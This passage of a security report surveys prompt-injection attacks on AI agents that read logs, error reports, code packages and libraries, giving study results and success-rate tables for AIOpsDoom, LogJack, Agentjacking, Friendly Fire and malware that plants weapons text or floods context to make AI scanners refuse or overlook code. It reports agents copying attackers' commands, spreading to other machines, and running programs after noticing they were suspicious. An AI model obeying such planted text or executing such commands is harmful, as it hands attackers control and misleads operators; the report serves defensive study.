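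That figure counts proposed repairs, and no engineer reviewed them, so the experiment doesn't show how many a person would have rejected. Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, compared each proposal with the repair the attacker wanted, and the team found no mistakes in the 20 judgements it checked by hand. The applications had no real fault when the attack began, so the agent had to choose between the planted cause and the correct conclusion that somebody was sending junk requests. In a real outage, it would have to weigh the planted cause against evidence of an actual failure. But an attacker who can set off an alert at will doesn't need to wait for an outage, so a healthy system is a fair test of this attack.

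The attack succeeded least often on a hotel-booking application, at 82%. An outsider could get only the address of the requested page into that application's telemetry, and web addresses replace spaces and punctuation with codes that garble a sentence. On an online shop, AIOpsDoom produced only five or six poisoned entries for every hundred requests, because that application logs little of what visitors send. The attack still succeeded 92% of the time. Most failures there happened because the agent never came across a poisoned entry.

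The attack succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against GPT-4o. Even the most resistant combination of agent and model proposed the attacker's repair in 82% of trials. The same combination completed only half of 36 ordinary fault-finding runs with no attack. The two kinds of task are too different for a strict comparison, but an agent that often can't find the real cause of a fault has little evidence with which to reject a planted one.

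Running the agent on a schedule instead of in response to alerts doesn't avoid the problem. The team tried this with the most resistant combination and gave it no hint that anything was wrong. It still found the errors the attack had left behind and proposed the harmful repair in 11 of 15 runs.

### Why ten ordinary injections failed

To find out how much the false explanation mattered, Pasquini and colleagues replaced it with ten standard prompt injection texts from public sources, but kept the harmful repair that followed. The texts included orders to ignore the model's instructions and requests to play a character without rules. The team tried each text three times on the social network with GPT-4o and the simpler of the two agent designs, the easiest target in the main tests. They also switched off the external safety filters, so that only the agent could stop an attack.

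None of the ten worked. In 54% of the runs, the agent recognised the text as malicious and recommended countermeasures. In another 43% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else, and in the remaining few it ran out of time.

Like Pandey and Bhujang, the team thinks that model makers have trained current models against such familiar wording. An order to drop the task also stands out because nothing in the task calls for it. But the agent is looking for a cause of the errors, and the attacker's explanation fits the evidence because the attacker produced the errors and wrote the explanation to match them.

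The ten texts were a weak baseline, though. Several came from attempts to make chatbots break their content rules and mentioned a novel, a film villain or a customer's delayed order, which look out of place in a server log whatever the instruction. None was a forged note from a senior engineer, the kind of payload that most often produced false labels in Pandey and Bhujang's undefended test. The comparison therefore shows that generic injections fail against this agent and a tailored explanation succeeds, but not whether the explanation is essential or any text that sounds like routine maintenance would work.

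### Running a command found in a log

Many of the payloads in LogJack sound like maintenance advice but explain very little. A typical one reports an error, cites the number of an invented company procedure and gives a command to run. Shah wrote 32 attacks, some disguised like this and others openly suspicious, and placed them in five kinds of record on Amazon's cloud service. Six of the attacks would give the attacker remote code execution. Another ten records contained realistic errors and no attack.

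In April 2026, eight models investigated these records with three tools for reading data and two for running commands. The software around the model intercepted every command, so none ran. Each model received each payload five times under each set of instructions, for a total of 160 trials per model per set.

The main instructions told the model that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. Shah counted how often the first dangerous command was a word-for-word copy of the attacker's, and how often the model issued any dangerous command. A command counted as dangerous if it matched a list of patterns, such as changing access permissions or downloading and running a program. The last column gives the copying rate when the instructions also told the model not to make any fixes.

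| Model | Copied the attacker's command | Any dangerous command | Any dangerous command, harmless records | Recognised the attack | Copied the command despite "no fixes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 8.8% | 0.6% |
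| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10.0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80.0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 71.9% | 0% |

A short pretext is enough to get many models to follow an attacker's instructions. GPT-4o refused an openly suspicious payload in all five trials but ran a disguised one in all five. Devstral explained that the logs documented the solution, then granted the permissions an attacker had asked for. Across the six payloads for remote code execution, Llama and Gemini each complied in 29 of 30 trials and GPT-4o in 22. Six of the eight models ran at least some of these payloads, and the two Claude models ran none.

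The first column understates what an attacker would get, because a model that changes one detail of the command isn't counted as copying it. The second column overstates it for some models, because they also issue dangerous commands when there is no attack. Llama did so on 44% of the harmless records, some of which described resolved incidents. An agent like that is unsafe with cloud permissions even if nobody attacks it.

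Telling the models not to carry out fixes brought seven of the eight close to zero and also ended the dangerous commands on harmless records. It works by limiting the agent to giving advice again. Shah counted only commands, so the result doesn't measure how often the model's report recommended the attacker's command to an engineer. AIOpsDoom's success rate is based entirely on recommendations, and by that measure the instruction might look much less effective.

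### Recognising an attack and acting anyway

Claude Opus 4.6 recognised more attacks than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but it copied the attacker's command in 14 trials, while Sonnet never did. Recognising an attack evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse it. Gemini 2.5 Pro once identified a payload as suspicious and removed the part that would have sent data to an outside address. It then ran the rest of the attacker's command, which changed a setting on a live system. Shah calls this "sanitize and execute".

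Sonnet issued a dangerous command of its own in 31 of its 160 trials (19.4%), either to investigate or to repair something. Shah attributes these commands to the influence of the poisoned records. This is plausible for Sonnet, which issued no dangerous commands on harmless records. It is much less plausible for Opus, which issued them slightly more often on harmless records (18%) than on poisoned ones (15.6%). Much of the attacker's apparent influence on Opus may just be the model's tendency to make changes readily.

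Separate filters did worse than the models at recognising the payloads. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one of the 32, the most blatant, and Google's Model Armor caught none. An open-source classifier also caught one but wrongly flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter could not catch any because it doesn't inspect what an agent's tools return. Google told Shah that such bypasses fall outside its reward programme for reported flaws. According to the same study, all the filters detected the payloads without the surrounding log text. Time stamps, error levels and service names apparently make a command look like a normal part of the record.

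Pasquini and colleagues got similar results with their false explanations. Microsoft's filter and Meta's Prompt-Guard 2 missed every payload, and a research system called DataSentinel caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm, but a filter that flags so little will rarely raise one. The team's own defence, AIOpsShield, replaces attacker-written fields with neutral labels before the agent reads them.

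### A forensic agent and the attacker's own machine

Forensic agents give an attacker more opportunity than the agents in these tests, because investigators use them on machines that someone has already broken into. The attacker can leave text almost anywhere on such a machine and knows that somebody will eventually examine it.

Nakajima, who works in incident response at NTT DATA, studied this case for the Black Hat Asia conference in 2026. The agent in the study controlled Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many computers at once and can also run commands on them. The agent did so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The attacker controlled one Windows computer and planted a payload in a scheduled task, an entry that tells Windows to run a program at a set time. When the agent listed the scheduled tasks, the tool's reply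 contained the payload.

The payload started with closing brackets, as in Tenable's attack on Google's assistant, so the rest looked like a new message from outside the evidence. In a second version, the attacker put the payload in a technical field of a web server's response, and the agent read it while looking up a suspicious connection.

Nakajima demonstrated attacks with three goals. To hide, the attacker made the agent report that it had found no threat. To mislead, the attacker made it flag a legitimate update task for Microsoft's web browser as malicious, and the agent invented reasons for doing so. To exploit the agent, the attacker used it to run commands with Velociraptor's high privileges.

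A direct instruction to start an unknown program was more likely to make the model suspect an injection, so the planted task only asked the agent to open a text file as part of its investigation. The attacker then led the agent through small steps that each resembled forensic work, such as listing a folder, until it started a program that gave the attacker remote control with the tool's privileges. In another demonstration, the agent looked for other computers connected to Velociraptor, found one running Linux, and downloaded and ran the attacker's program there. In a third, the agent sent sensitive data out through a Velociraptor feature for consulting an outside AI service.

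The spread to a second computer is the most serious of these results. Investigators had connected the agent to both machines to examine them, and the attacker used that connection to move from one to the other. Restricting the agent to Velociraptor's investigator role, which can collect evidence but can't run arbitrary commands, prevents the exploits but not the false reports, because an agent needs no special permission to write that it found nothing.

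Nakajima measured a success rate only for hiding. Four models each worked under four versions of the analyst's request, which ranged from a detailed one to a casual one. Fifty runs of each combination made 800 trials. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded:

| Analyst's request | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 flash-lite | Gemini 2.5 flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed steps and fixed format | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
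| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual question | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

The payload posed as a priority order from a security administrator, much like the ordinary injections that failed against the agent in the AIOpsDoom tests. Here it worked nearly every time against Qwen3, the model Nakajima chose for the demonstrations. The broken record structure may account for some of this success, since the order no longer seemed to be part of the evidence. The models also differ. A run without the brackets would separate the two effects, but the slides report none.

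Nakajima credits the low rates in the first row to the fixed format, which leaves the model little room to change its answer. That is probably part of the explanation, because a forged sentence is almost exactly what a casual analyst requests when asking for a one-sentence impression, but it doesn't fit a form with separate fields for reasons and indicators. The detailed request also included a sample answer in which the computer was suspicious, which may have made the model more likely to raise an alarm. A fixed format doesn't always help. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, a fixed set of answers made forged notes more effective at producing a false label. An attacker who knew the format could also write a payload to fit it, which Nakajima didn't test.

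The wording of the request matters in practice because analysts write a new one each time. If a team tests its agent with a carefully written request but then lets tired analysts type whatever they like, the test doesn't reflect how the agent is used.

### Fake error reports

Engineers increasingly ask coding agents to investigate production errors, and these agents usually have free access to the engineer's computer. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on these agents, which the company named Agentjacking. The attack uses Sentry, a popular service that collects error reports from websites and apps.

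A website that uses Sentry includes a key in its code so that visitors' browsers can report errors. Anyone can read the key and use it to send a report, though not to see other people's. An attacker sends a false error with a section that looks like Sentry's own advice for fixing it. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent fetches the report over MCP and runs the recommended command, which downloads and starts the attacker's program. That program runs with the developer's privileges and can read the passwords and access keys that developers often keep in their working environment.

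The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that the attack worked on the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, with an 85% success rate in controlled tests. Forkast gives that figure for Claude Code alone, so it may not apply to the other two. More than 100 agents acted on the injected errors, some at real organisations, including very large companies.

Tenet Security also counted 2,388 exposed organisations, meaning those with a public key that accepts reports. Such keys are public by design. Only organisations whose developers let an agent read the reports and run commands are open to the attack, and nobody has counted them. Tenet sells protection for AI agents, and its conclusion that only monitoring the running agent can catch the attack favours such products.

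The Next Web reports that the agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. In LogJack, by contrast, an instruction not to carry out fixes stopped almost every model. A model can follow a ban on fixes without judging anything it reads, but to ignore untrusted data it first has to work out which data that is, and the payload is made to look like it comes from a trusted source.

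Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its underlying cause, calling the problem "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one piece of text. *Emerging threats*, Nutrient's account of finding such a report in its own system, helps explain Sentry's position. Nutrient points out that an error service has to accept reports from browsers it doesn't control. A digital signature wouldn't help much, because anyone could copy the signing key out of the website's code.

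Nutrient's fake alerts appeared on 3 June 2026. According to them, the code did not need to change and the engineer should first run a diagnostic program. The program's publisher name differed from Sentry's real one by one letter. The alerts also included what seemed to be output from an earlier run, marked as out of date. Their tags resembled permission settings for an AI agent. One listed the type of command the agent could use, and another marked a code search as not required.

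The engineer had never seen this error and couldn't find it online, so he asked his coding agent about it. The agent refused to run the program and warned him about the name. Nutrient's security team then analyzed the program without running it. The program would have sent its operator every environment variable, the named settings in which developers often store passwords, and then reported that it had found no problems. It also checked which AI coding tool had started it. Because the harmful part ran only on request, scanners that look for code that runs during installation would have missed it.

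It is unclear who sent the alerts. The program labelled its traffic as a responsible-disclosure scan by Tenet, and Nutrient took this label for a disguise. But the label may have been true, because Tenet was testing the same method on real organisations and told Sentry about it on the day Nutrient's alerts appeared. The case shows that such a report can reach an engineer through a working company's normal channels, but it is poor evidence that criminals were already using the method.

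It is also only one refusal, and the agent had the clue of a misspelt publisher name, which is easy to check against the real one. Another attacker might use a new name that doesn't imitate a real publisher's, which would give the agent less evidence.

### From one trusted tool to another

In August 2026, Tenet followed up with the firewall attack in which a blocked request left its payload in the log. SecurityWeek reports that the attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code. A rule in Cloudflare's recommended firewall configuration blocked and logged the request.

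Tenet's rates of 85% and 90% seem hard to reconcile with LogJack, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied an injected command. One likely reason is that LogJack used a fixed list of payloads, while Tenet reported results for attacks it had refined, in one test with an AI agent that learned from each refusal. The reports also name the product, Claude Code, but not the model it was running. The 90% rate comes from only ten tries, and nine successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Still, the results show that a perfect score against a published list of payloads doesn't make an agent safe from someone refining attacks against that particular agent.

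The same research included Datadog, a service companies use to monitor their systems. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys exposed on the internet. An attacker with one of these keys can plant a false urgent alert. When an engineer then asks an agent to check for errors, the agent runs the attacker's command. In the test, Claude Code handed over cloud passwords this way.

On Sentry, the attack passed through two agents. Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, reads error reports and suggests fixes. Seer read the attacker's report and adopted the false fix as its own. A coding agent then received the fix from Seer and carried it out. The fix now came from a tool that the developer had chosen to trust, rather than from an anonymous visitor. A rule that tells the coding agent to distrust error reports might not cover advice from Seer.

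Almost certainly fewer than half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable to these attacks, although Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports that half are. Cloudflare and Datadog each have nearly half of those companies as customers, but a customer is at risk only if it lets an agent both read the logs and change settings or run commands.

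The magazine also reports that an attacker can leave a back door in an agent's configuration, memory or tools. The agent could then keep working for the attacker in later sessions, even after the victim has deleted the log entry that started the attack.

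## Can malicious files fool or silence an AI scanner?

A malicious file can silence an AI scanner, at least when the scanner is a general-purpose model with a strict guardrail. In a June 2026 test, Claude refused to analyse a malicious file that opened with text about weapons, and Gemini refused by one of two routes. There is less evidence that a file can trick a scanner into labelling it clean. Attackers have tried this since at least 2025, but their payloads were crude, and no one has confirmed that any of the payloads described below got past a product in use.

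A file gives an attacker more room than a log field does. The attacker can put a long payload in comments, which the computer skips, or in stored text that the program never uses. Both carry little risk of breaking the malicious code, and a model that reads the file will read the payload too. Researchers used the same freedom in 2019 to beat Cylance's scanner by adding harmless text to the end of malicious programs.

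### Asking for a clean verdict

In June 2025, Check Point Research described a malware sample named Skynet by its author. Someone in the Netherlands had uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal, a website that checks submitted files with many security products. The program contained text telling any model that read it to forget its instructions, act as a calculator, and confirm that it understood by replying that it had detected no malware. Even a model that only acknowledged the order would have given a reply worded like a clean verdict, and software that searched the reply for that wording would have let the file through.

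Check Point's researchers gave the code to two OpenAI models from April 2025, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both carried on with the analysis. This tested only one payload on two models, so it is weak evidence about the method in general. But the result is consistent with Pandey and Bhujang's later tests, in which direct overrides like Skynet's never produced a false label.

Skynet may have been unfinished malware. It looked for signs of a sandbox and tried to read the victim's private login key, but it printed the results to the screen instead of sending them anywhere. It also set up resources that it never used. Check Point's researchers thought it was a component or an experiment, and could only guess why the author had included the payload.

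The second case did steal data. JavaScript programmers download ready-made code packages from npm, a public registry. One package, eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, imitates a popular add-on for a code-checking tool. It copies the real add-on's description but contains no working add-on. Installing it sends the computer's environment variables, including any passwords stored there, to the attacker. In version 1.2.1, the security company Koi found a line of text that the code never uses. It contained an instruction for the reader to forget everything it knew and a claim that the code was legitimate and had passed internal tests.

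The package is older than Skynet, but its injected text may not be. The Hacker News dates the upload to February 2024, and a project run by OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, identified version 1.1.6 as malicious on the 20th of that month. Koi reports the injected text only in version 1.2.1, which the attacker published later, on a date Koi doesn't give. So the package doesn't prove that attackers were writing for AI scanners in early 2024.

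Koi doesn't know whether the text ever fooled a tool. The package had 18,988 downloads by the time The Hacker News covered it, but there is a simpler explanation for that number. The registry never removed the package, and the vulnerability databases listed only the version that OpenSSF had caught. The attacker evaded those databases by changing the version number, so developers who installed a later version got no warning.

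The payload also backfired, since it was the injected text that made Koi's scanner flag the package. (Koi sells that scanner, and looking for such text is one of its advertised features.)

The line combines a direct override, like Skynet's, with a claim about internal testing. That claim is closer to forged authority, which worked far better than direct overrides in Pandey and Bhujang's tests. It is unconvincing here because a stranger's package on a public registry has no obvious "internal" tester, but a better-written excuse might be more effective, as believable stories were in Canale's tests.

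AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks*, published in July 2026, predicts that attackers will increasingly hide instructions in comments, documentation and test files to make AI reviewers approve malicious packages or skip a particular file. The post describes no case in which this had worked.

### How the Shai-Hulud campaign reached AI scanners

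The largest known use of text aimed at AI scanners came from Shai-Hulud, a series of supply-chain attacks on public code registries. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that victims later install. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* traces the series from September 2025, when attackers tricked maintainers of npm packages into revealing their login details. The malicious code was a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It added a copy of itself to every package a compromised maintainer controlled, then republished the package.

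Later waves bypassed one safeguard after another. In March 2026, the attackers compromised Trivy, a program companies use to scan their software for vulnerabilities, and used it to reach PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. In May they ran their code inside the build system of a legitimate project, TanStack. The resulting malicious packages carried valid certificates of origin because they came from the project's real build system. Within six minutes, 84 of these releases appeared. In another attack that month, about 314 releases appeared within six seconds.

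A certificate of origin doesn't help against packages like these, so somebody or something has to read the code, and no person can read 84 packages in six minutes. A language model is well suited to this job, and can often tell that a file is suspicious even when the attacker has scrambled the code to defeat scanners that look for fixed patterns. An attacker who has already beaten the other checks therefore has good reason to target the model next.

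On 12 May, TeamPCP, the group thought to be responsible, published the worm's source code for anyone to use. Zscaler is confident about who ran the earlier waves but much less confident about the later ones. Sources also use the worm's names inconsistently, so the names don't establish who ran each wave. Zscaler uses Miasma for the March attack that reached PyPI, while SC Media's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hades variant affects 23 PyPI package versions* describes Miasma as a variant that focused on npm.

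The text aimed at AI scanners appeared on PyPI in early June, in a wave called Hades. The attackers published malicious versions of real packages for biological research, along with packages whose names were one typo away from popular ones. Once active, the packages downloaded a JavaScript runtime and used it to run a file that stole passwords and access keys. In *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, Socket counts 60 affected releases on PyPI and 411 on npm across the wider campaign.

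A scanner loses most of its value if it catches such a package late. StepSecurity, a company that protects software build systems, found that Hades also installs a background program that checks every minute for 72 hours whether a stolen GitHub access key still works. If the owner has cancelled the key, the program deletes the owner's files.

### Two accounts of the same comment

The file that does the stealing begins with a long comment, and the companies that analysed it disagree about the comment's purpose. Socket says it contains fake system instructions and material on subjects that AI companies forbid, and seems designed to make a model refuse. *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts*, from Tom's Hardware, adds that the comment includes a claim that the model has no safety rules, followed by a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. StepSecurity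 instead describes an order to ignore the scrambled code and report the package as verified and clean. Zscaler relies on StepSecurity's account and treats refusal as a second way such a scanner could fail.

Six of the seven packages that StepSecurity lists are also on Socket's list, with the same version numbers. Both companies' accounts may be partly right, because a long comment could contain both a forbidden request and an order to report a clean file. The accounts also differ on how the packages start the malicious code. StepSecurity says a readable Python file starts it, while Socket says a compiled component does. One company may have generalised from a single sample.

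The evidence better supports the view that the text was meant to make the model refuse. Another researcher found a similar text in an npm package from the same campaign, and it contained no request for a clean verdict.

None of these accounts shows that the comment got Hades past a scanner, or that a scanner withstood it. Socket reports that its AI scanner identified a malicious package from this wave, langchain-core-mcp, but that package contained only the part that starts the attack, which searched the victim's computer for the stealing file. That file, which contained the comment, was supposed to come from somewhere else, so the scanner never had to read the comment. The detection therefore doesn't show that the comment failed to stop Socket's scanner, a possibility a reader raised when *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) quoted Socket's findings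 on a security blog.

### How a guardrail cuts off an analysis

*The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) gives the clearest account of the refusal attack. Cohen is a researcher at JFrog, which sells tools for managing and securing software packages. The sample was the npm package mentioned above. It opened with text made to look like classified documents about weapon systems. Below that was the malicious code, scrambled into one long string that the program would decode and run as soon as someone installed the package.

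The guardrail around the model checks both the input and the answer for subjects such as weapons. When it finds one, it ends the response and returns a refusal, whether the text was a request from the user or part of a file under examination.

Cohen watched the model generate some of the responses. It had started to identify the scrambled code and even the planted text before the guardrail deleted the unfinished analysis. The operator received nothing, even though the model had interpreted the file correctly.

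A guardrail that checks the whole file will react to a forbidden passage anywhere in it. Putting the passage first helps the attacker mainly against tools that read a file piece by piece, because the refusal then comes before the tool reads any of the malicious code.

Provoking a refusal is easier than getting a clean verdict because the attacker doesn't have to overcome the training that makes models ignore instructions from untrusted sources. The guardrail only has to work as designed, and its developers have worked hard to make it react to nuclear and biological weapons every time. The attacker can also test a passage on a public chatbot before using it. Cohen points out that a more cautious model gives attackers "a more reliable off switch."

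Makers of guardrails can't simply exempt any text presented as a file for analysis, because people who wanted forbidden help would then present their requests that way. Exemptions for verified security teams are more promising, but they have to cover the subjects that attackers use. A security team has an obvious reason to ask for looser rules on malicious code, but not on nuclear and biological weapons, which the attackers chose.

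### The same file, by different routes

Cohen gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them. In the table below, "API" means the interface through which other software calls a model.

| Model | Route | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | Chatbot, API and coding agent | Refused by every route |
| Gemini | API | Refused |
| Gemini | Chatbot | Identified the malicious code |
| ChatGPT | Not broken down by route | Identified the malicious code and the planted text |
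| DeepSeek | Not broken down by route | Identified the malicious code and the planted text |
| Qwen | On the tester's own computer | Identified the malicious code and the planted text |

The two Gemini results are the most useful. They suggest that the outcome depended more on the software around the model than on the model's ability, although the chatbot and the API may also have been running different versions. An automated scanner would use the API, which is where the failure occurred, so a team that got a good answer from the chatbot would not have learned how its scanner would handle the same file.

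Choosing a model for its resistance to injected commands wouldn't have helped either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never copied an attacker's command in Shah's tests, but Claude was the only model in Cohen's test that refused by every route. A model used as a scanner needs two separate abilities, resisting injected commands and continuing to analyze a file that mentions a forbidden subject.

Cohen doesn't report the model versions or the number of repeats, and warns that results will change as vendors adjust their guardrails. Cohen also doesn't compare the results with those for the same file without the weapons text. Guardrails can react to malicious code as well as to weapons, so some of the refusals might have happened without the planted text. The tested products were also general-purpose, whereas a company that sells malware scanning may have its own arrangement with a model's maker, or may run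 an open model with no separate guardrail, as in the Qwen test.

One more result agrees with Cohen's. Tom's Hardware reports that a user of the social network X gave the Hades file to Anthropic's Fable model and got a notice that the chat had been paused. The magazine calls this "by no means scientific" and doesn't expect the trick to work widely, because it assumes companies set up dedicated scanning models more carefully.

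### What happens after a refusal

A refusal helps the attacker only if the pipeline fails open, which ordinary programming can cause. For example, a scanner might prompt the model for a list of suspicious behaviours and block any package with at least one entry. A refusal contains no entries, so the package passes. Another scanner might look for one of two labels in the reply, find neither, record an error and continue without blocking the package. Its developers may have intended this, because engineers will soon switch off a scanner that stops their work whenever the AI service is slow or unavailable.

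Zscaler and Cohen agree that a scanner should never count a refusal as a pass.

A person using a chatbot directly is much harder to fool this way. Tom's Hardware reports that the chat paused, which a developer would notice, although the article also describes a hypothetical case in which a chatbot tells a developer that a malicious package is safe. After a pause, the developer could open the file, see a request for nuclear weapons at the top of a package for biologists, and conclude within seconds that the package is malicious. The refusal attack mainly threatens pipelines in which nobody sees the refusal.

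Software could also delete comments before the model reads the file, since they don't affect what the program does. That would have removed the text from Hades, but an attacker can easily put it somewhere else. A commenter on Schneier's post pointed out that a model also reads variable names and code that never runs. Skynet and the fake npm add-on each stored their text as an ordinary string in the program rather than in a comment.

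Older detection methods don't depend on the model's answer. Cohen lists three signs that exposed this sample without any AI. The package supposedly contained only type definitions, which describe data for programmers, yet it ran a program during installation. It also decoded and ran a huge scrambled string, and it required a JavaScript tool that such a package doesn't need. Socket notes that pattern matching and checks on a program's behaviour still work against Hades, and calls the comment a practical trick against "naive LLM-first triage systems."

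Those methods have their own weaknesses, which is partly why companies added language models. According to AWS, attackers' code now often checks whether it is running in a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it is. Some attackers split the malicious steps across several packages that each look harmless. Others keep the key to their encrypted code on a server, so that nobody can decode it from the package alone. A language model is one of the tools that might still notice something odd about such a package. If the model refuses to assess it, the scanner has to rely on checks that these attackers have had years to study.

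### GuardBreaker

By the summer of 2026, a group with far narrower targets was also using the refusal trick. *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the Slovak security company ESET, describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program used only by this group to fetch more malicious code. In a comment in the script, the attackers had written a plain request for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

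UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* reports that the group has broken into networks and handed suitable victims to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. Ukraine's national computer emergency team had already described this chain of malicious programs in July.

ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected the target's defences to include an AI system. This fits the group's habits, since in other recent attacks it checked whether the victim's computer was running well-known analysis tools. But adding a comment takes almost no effort, so the group may have done it without knowing anything about this target, in case someone used a model to read the script. Reports on Hades had been public since early June, and UAC-0099 could have copied the idea from them,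 though there is no evidence that it did.

ESET reports an attempt but doesn't say that it worked, and its account includes no test of the script on any model. Cohen's results don't show whether it would work, because the file in that case opened with a long passage made to look like secret documents, and a guardrail might treat a single clumsy sentence in a script differently.

Juraj Janosik, who leads ESET's work on AI, told Help Net Security that some older layers of defence may be cheaper and more reliable than using complex AI models for every problem. ESET sells such layered products, but the Hades and npm cases support his point because their malicious code had several features that simple rules can catch.

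### Burying the malicious code

An attacker can also prevent a useful verdict by giving the model too much to read. Every model has a context window, the largest amount of text it can process at once. In June 2026, researchers at Socket found an npm package whose main file repeated the stock chatbot reply "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times. According to ESET, the aim was to fill the context window so that the model could not practically read the malicious script that followed.

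The phrase is about five tokens long, so 40,000 repetitions would fill a window of 200,000 tokens. A model with a window of a million tokens would still have room for the rest of the file. When a file exceeds the window, some scanners return an error, which raises the same question as a refusal. Others send only the first part of the file. That may be worse, because the model can truthfully report that it found nothing harmful in what it received, and the operator may not realise that the malicious code was cut off.

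Even a file that fits in the model's context window might cause trouble. In Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, genuine log entries seemed to make the model overlook a payload. An attacker who floods a file is trying to use the same effect to their advantage, so that the model overlooks the malicious code.

This particular flood should be easy to catch. Software can count repeated phrases without understanding the text, and a file made up almost entirely of one sentence is suspicious in itself. Filler that looked like real program code would be harder to distinguish from a large, legitimate file. It would also cost the defender more, since companies usually pay for a model by the token.

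According to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses Socket's report, the package combined the flood with forbidden content and fake instructions to the model, and hid scrambled code behind them. Socket's researchers thought the package might be a test of AI scanners, a protest or a joke. It is not known to have got past any scanner.

The lack of confirmed successes in these cases is only weak evidence that the tricks fail. Security companies write about malicious files after something has caught them, so a file that every scanner passed wouldn't appear in their reports. A victim's scanner logs from the day of the attack would show whether the model refused and whether the pipeline then let the file through. No published account of Hades, GuardBreaker or the npm packages includes these logs.

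### Emails and web pages

All these cases involve program code, but emails and web pages offer similar hiding places. Both are usually written in HTML, which allows comments and text that the reader never sees. An attacker could put a forbidden request there without alarming the intended victim.

The effect of a refusal would depend on where the model is used. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent reads emails that employees have already reported, so if it gave no answer, the alert could stay open for an analyst. A filter that checks mail before delivery would have to either hold the message, which annoys people when the message is genuine, or deliver it without a verdict.

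Attackers can also fool a scanner that checks web pages without injecting anything, because they control the server and can decide what each visitor gets. AWS describes servers that send a harmless decoy to anything resembling an ordinary browser and release the malicious code only to the attacker's own program. A phishing site could likewise send a decoy to a scanner it recognised, and the model would then give an accurate verdict on a page that no victim sees.

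## Can the code or system under test take over the agent testing it?

In July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, showed that a code library can take over the agent checking it. They asked Claude Code and Codex to test a library's security, and both agents ran an attacker's program hidden inside it. Systems attacked by penetration-testing agents can take over those agents in the same way. In two studies of such agents, the target's payload worked in more than nine out of ten runs.

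### Friendly Fire

In an attack they called Friendly Fire, the researchers added a few files to a copy of geopy, a popular Python library for looking up map coordinates. One was a program that would give an attacker remote code execution. The library's own code never started this program, so a developer who only used the library would not have run it.

The attack depended on the README, the introductory file in nearly every code project. The altered README recommended a script as a routine security check. The script mentioned several well-known code-checking tools but also started the hidden program. Claude Code often inspects a program before running it, so the researchers made the hidden program look like the compiled version of harmless source code stored beside it.

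Both agents were in a mode that lets them run most commands without the user's approval, called auto-mode in Claude Code and auto-review in Codex. An AI classifier checks the commands, and the user has to approve only those it flags as risky. These modes, which users had to switch on, are meant for long tasks that would otherwise require repeated approvals.

The planted text raised no alarm because it didn't give the agent an order or mention AI. It recommended the script to any reader as a good way to find security problems, which was the task the user had given the agent. Many honest projects include similar advice, so the wording alone isn't suspicious. The false explanations in AIOpsDoom worked for much the same reason.

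In an earlier, cruder attempt, the maintainer of jqwik, a tool for testing Java programs, planted text telling AI agents to delete the project's tests and code. According to the AI Now Institute, Claude Code noticed the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

The researchers also asked two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, whether the altered geopy contained any prompt injection. Both wrongly said no. The mistake is understandable, since the README reads like ordinary advice and only the script's behavior makes it malicious.

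### Noticing a mismatch and running the program anyway

In some runs, Claude Sonnet 5 ran the hidden program even after noticing that the program and its supposed source code weren't part of the real geopy. In others, Claude Opus 4.8 ran the program despite noticing that it didn't match the source code.

The experiment doesn't establish why. One likely reason is that a security review involves looking for oddities, so the agent may record a mismatch instead of stopping. It may even see running the program as a way to learn more about it. In LogJack, Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar gap between recognising an attack and refusing it.

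The classifier may also lack the evidence it needs. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (2026), by the pseudonymous researcher veganmosfet, explains that Claude Code's classifier sees the agent's requests to use tools but not what the tools return. This protects the classifier from payloads in the returned text, but it also prevents the classifier from checking a request against the files the agent has read. If the classifier worked this way in the Friendly Fire tests, it saw a request to run the project's own security script, which sounds like a normal part of a security review.

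### How far the result goes

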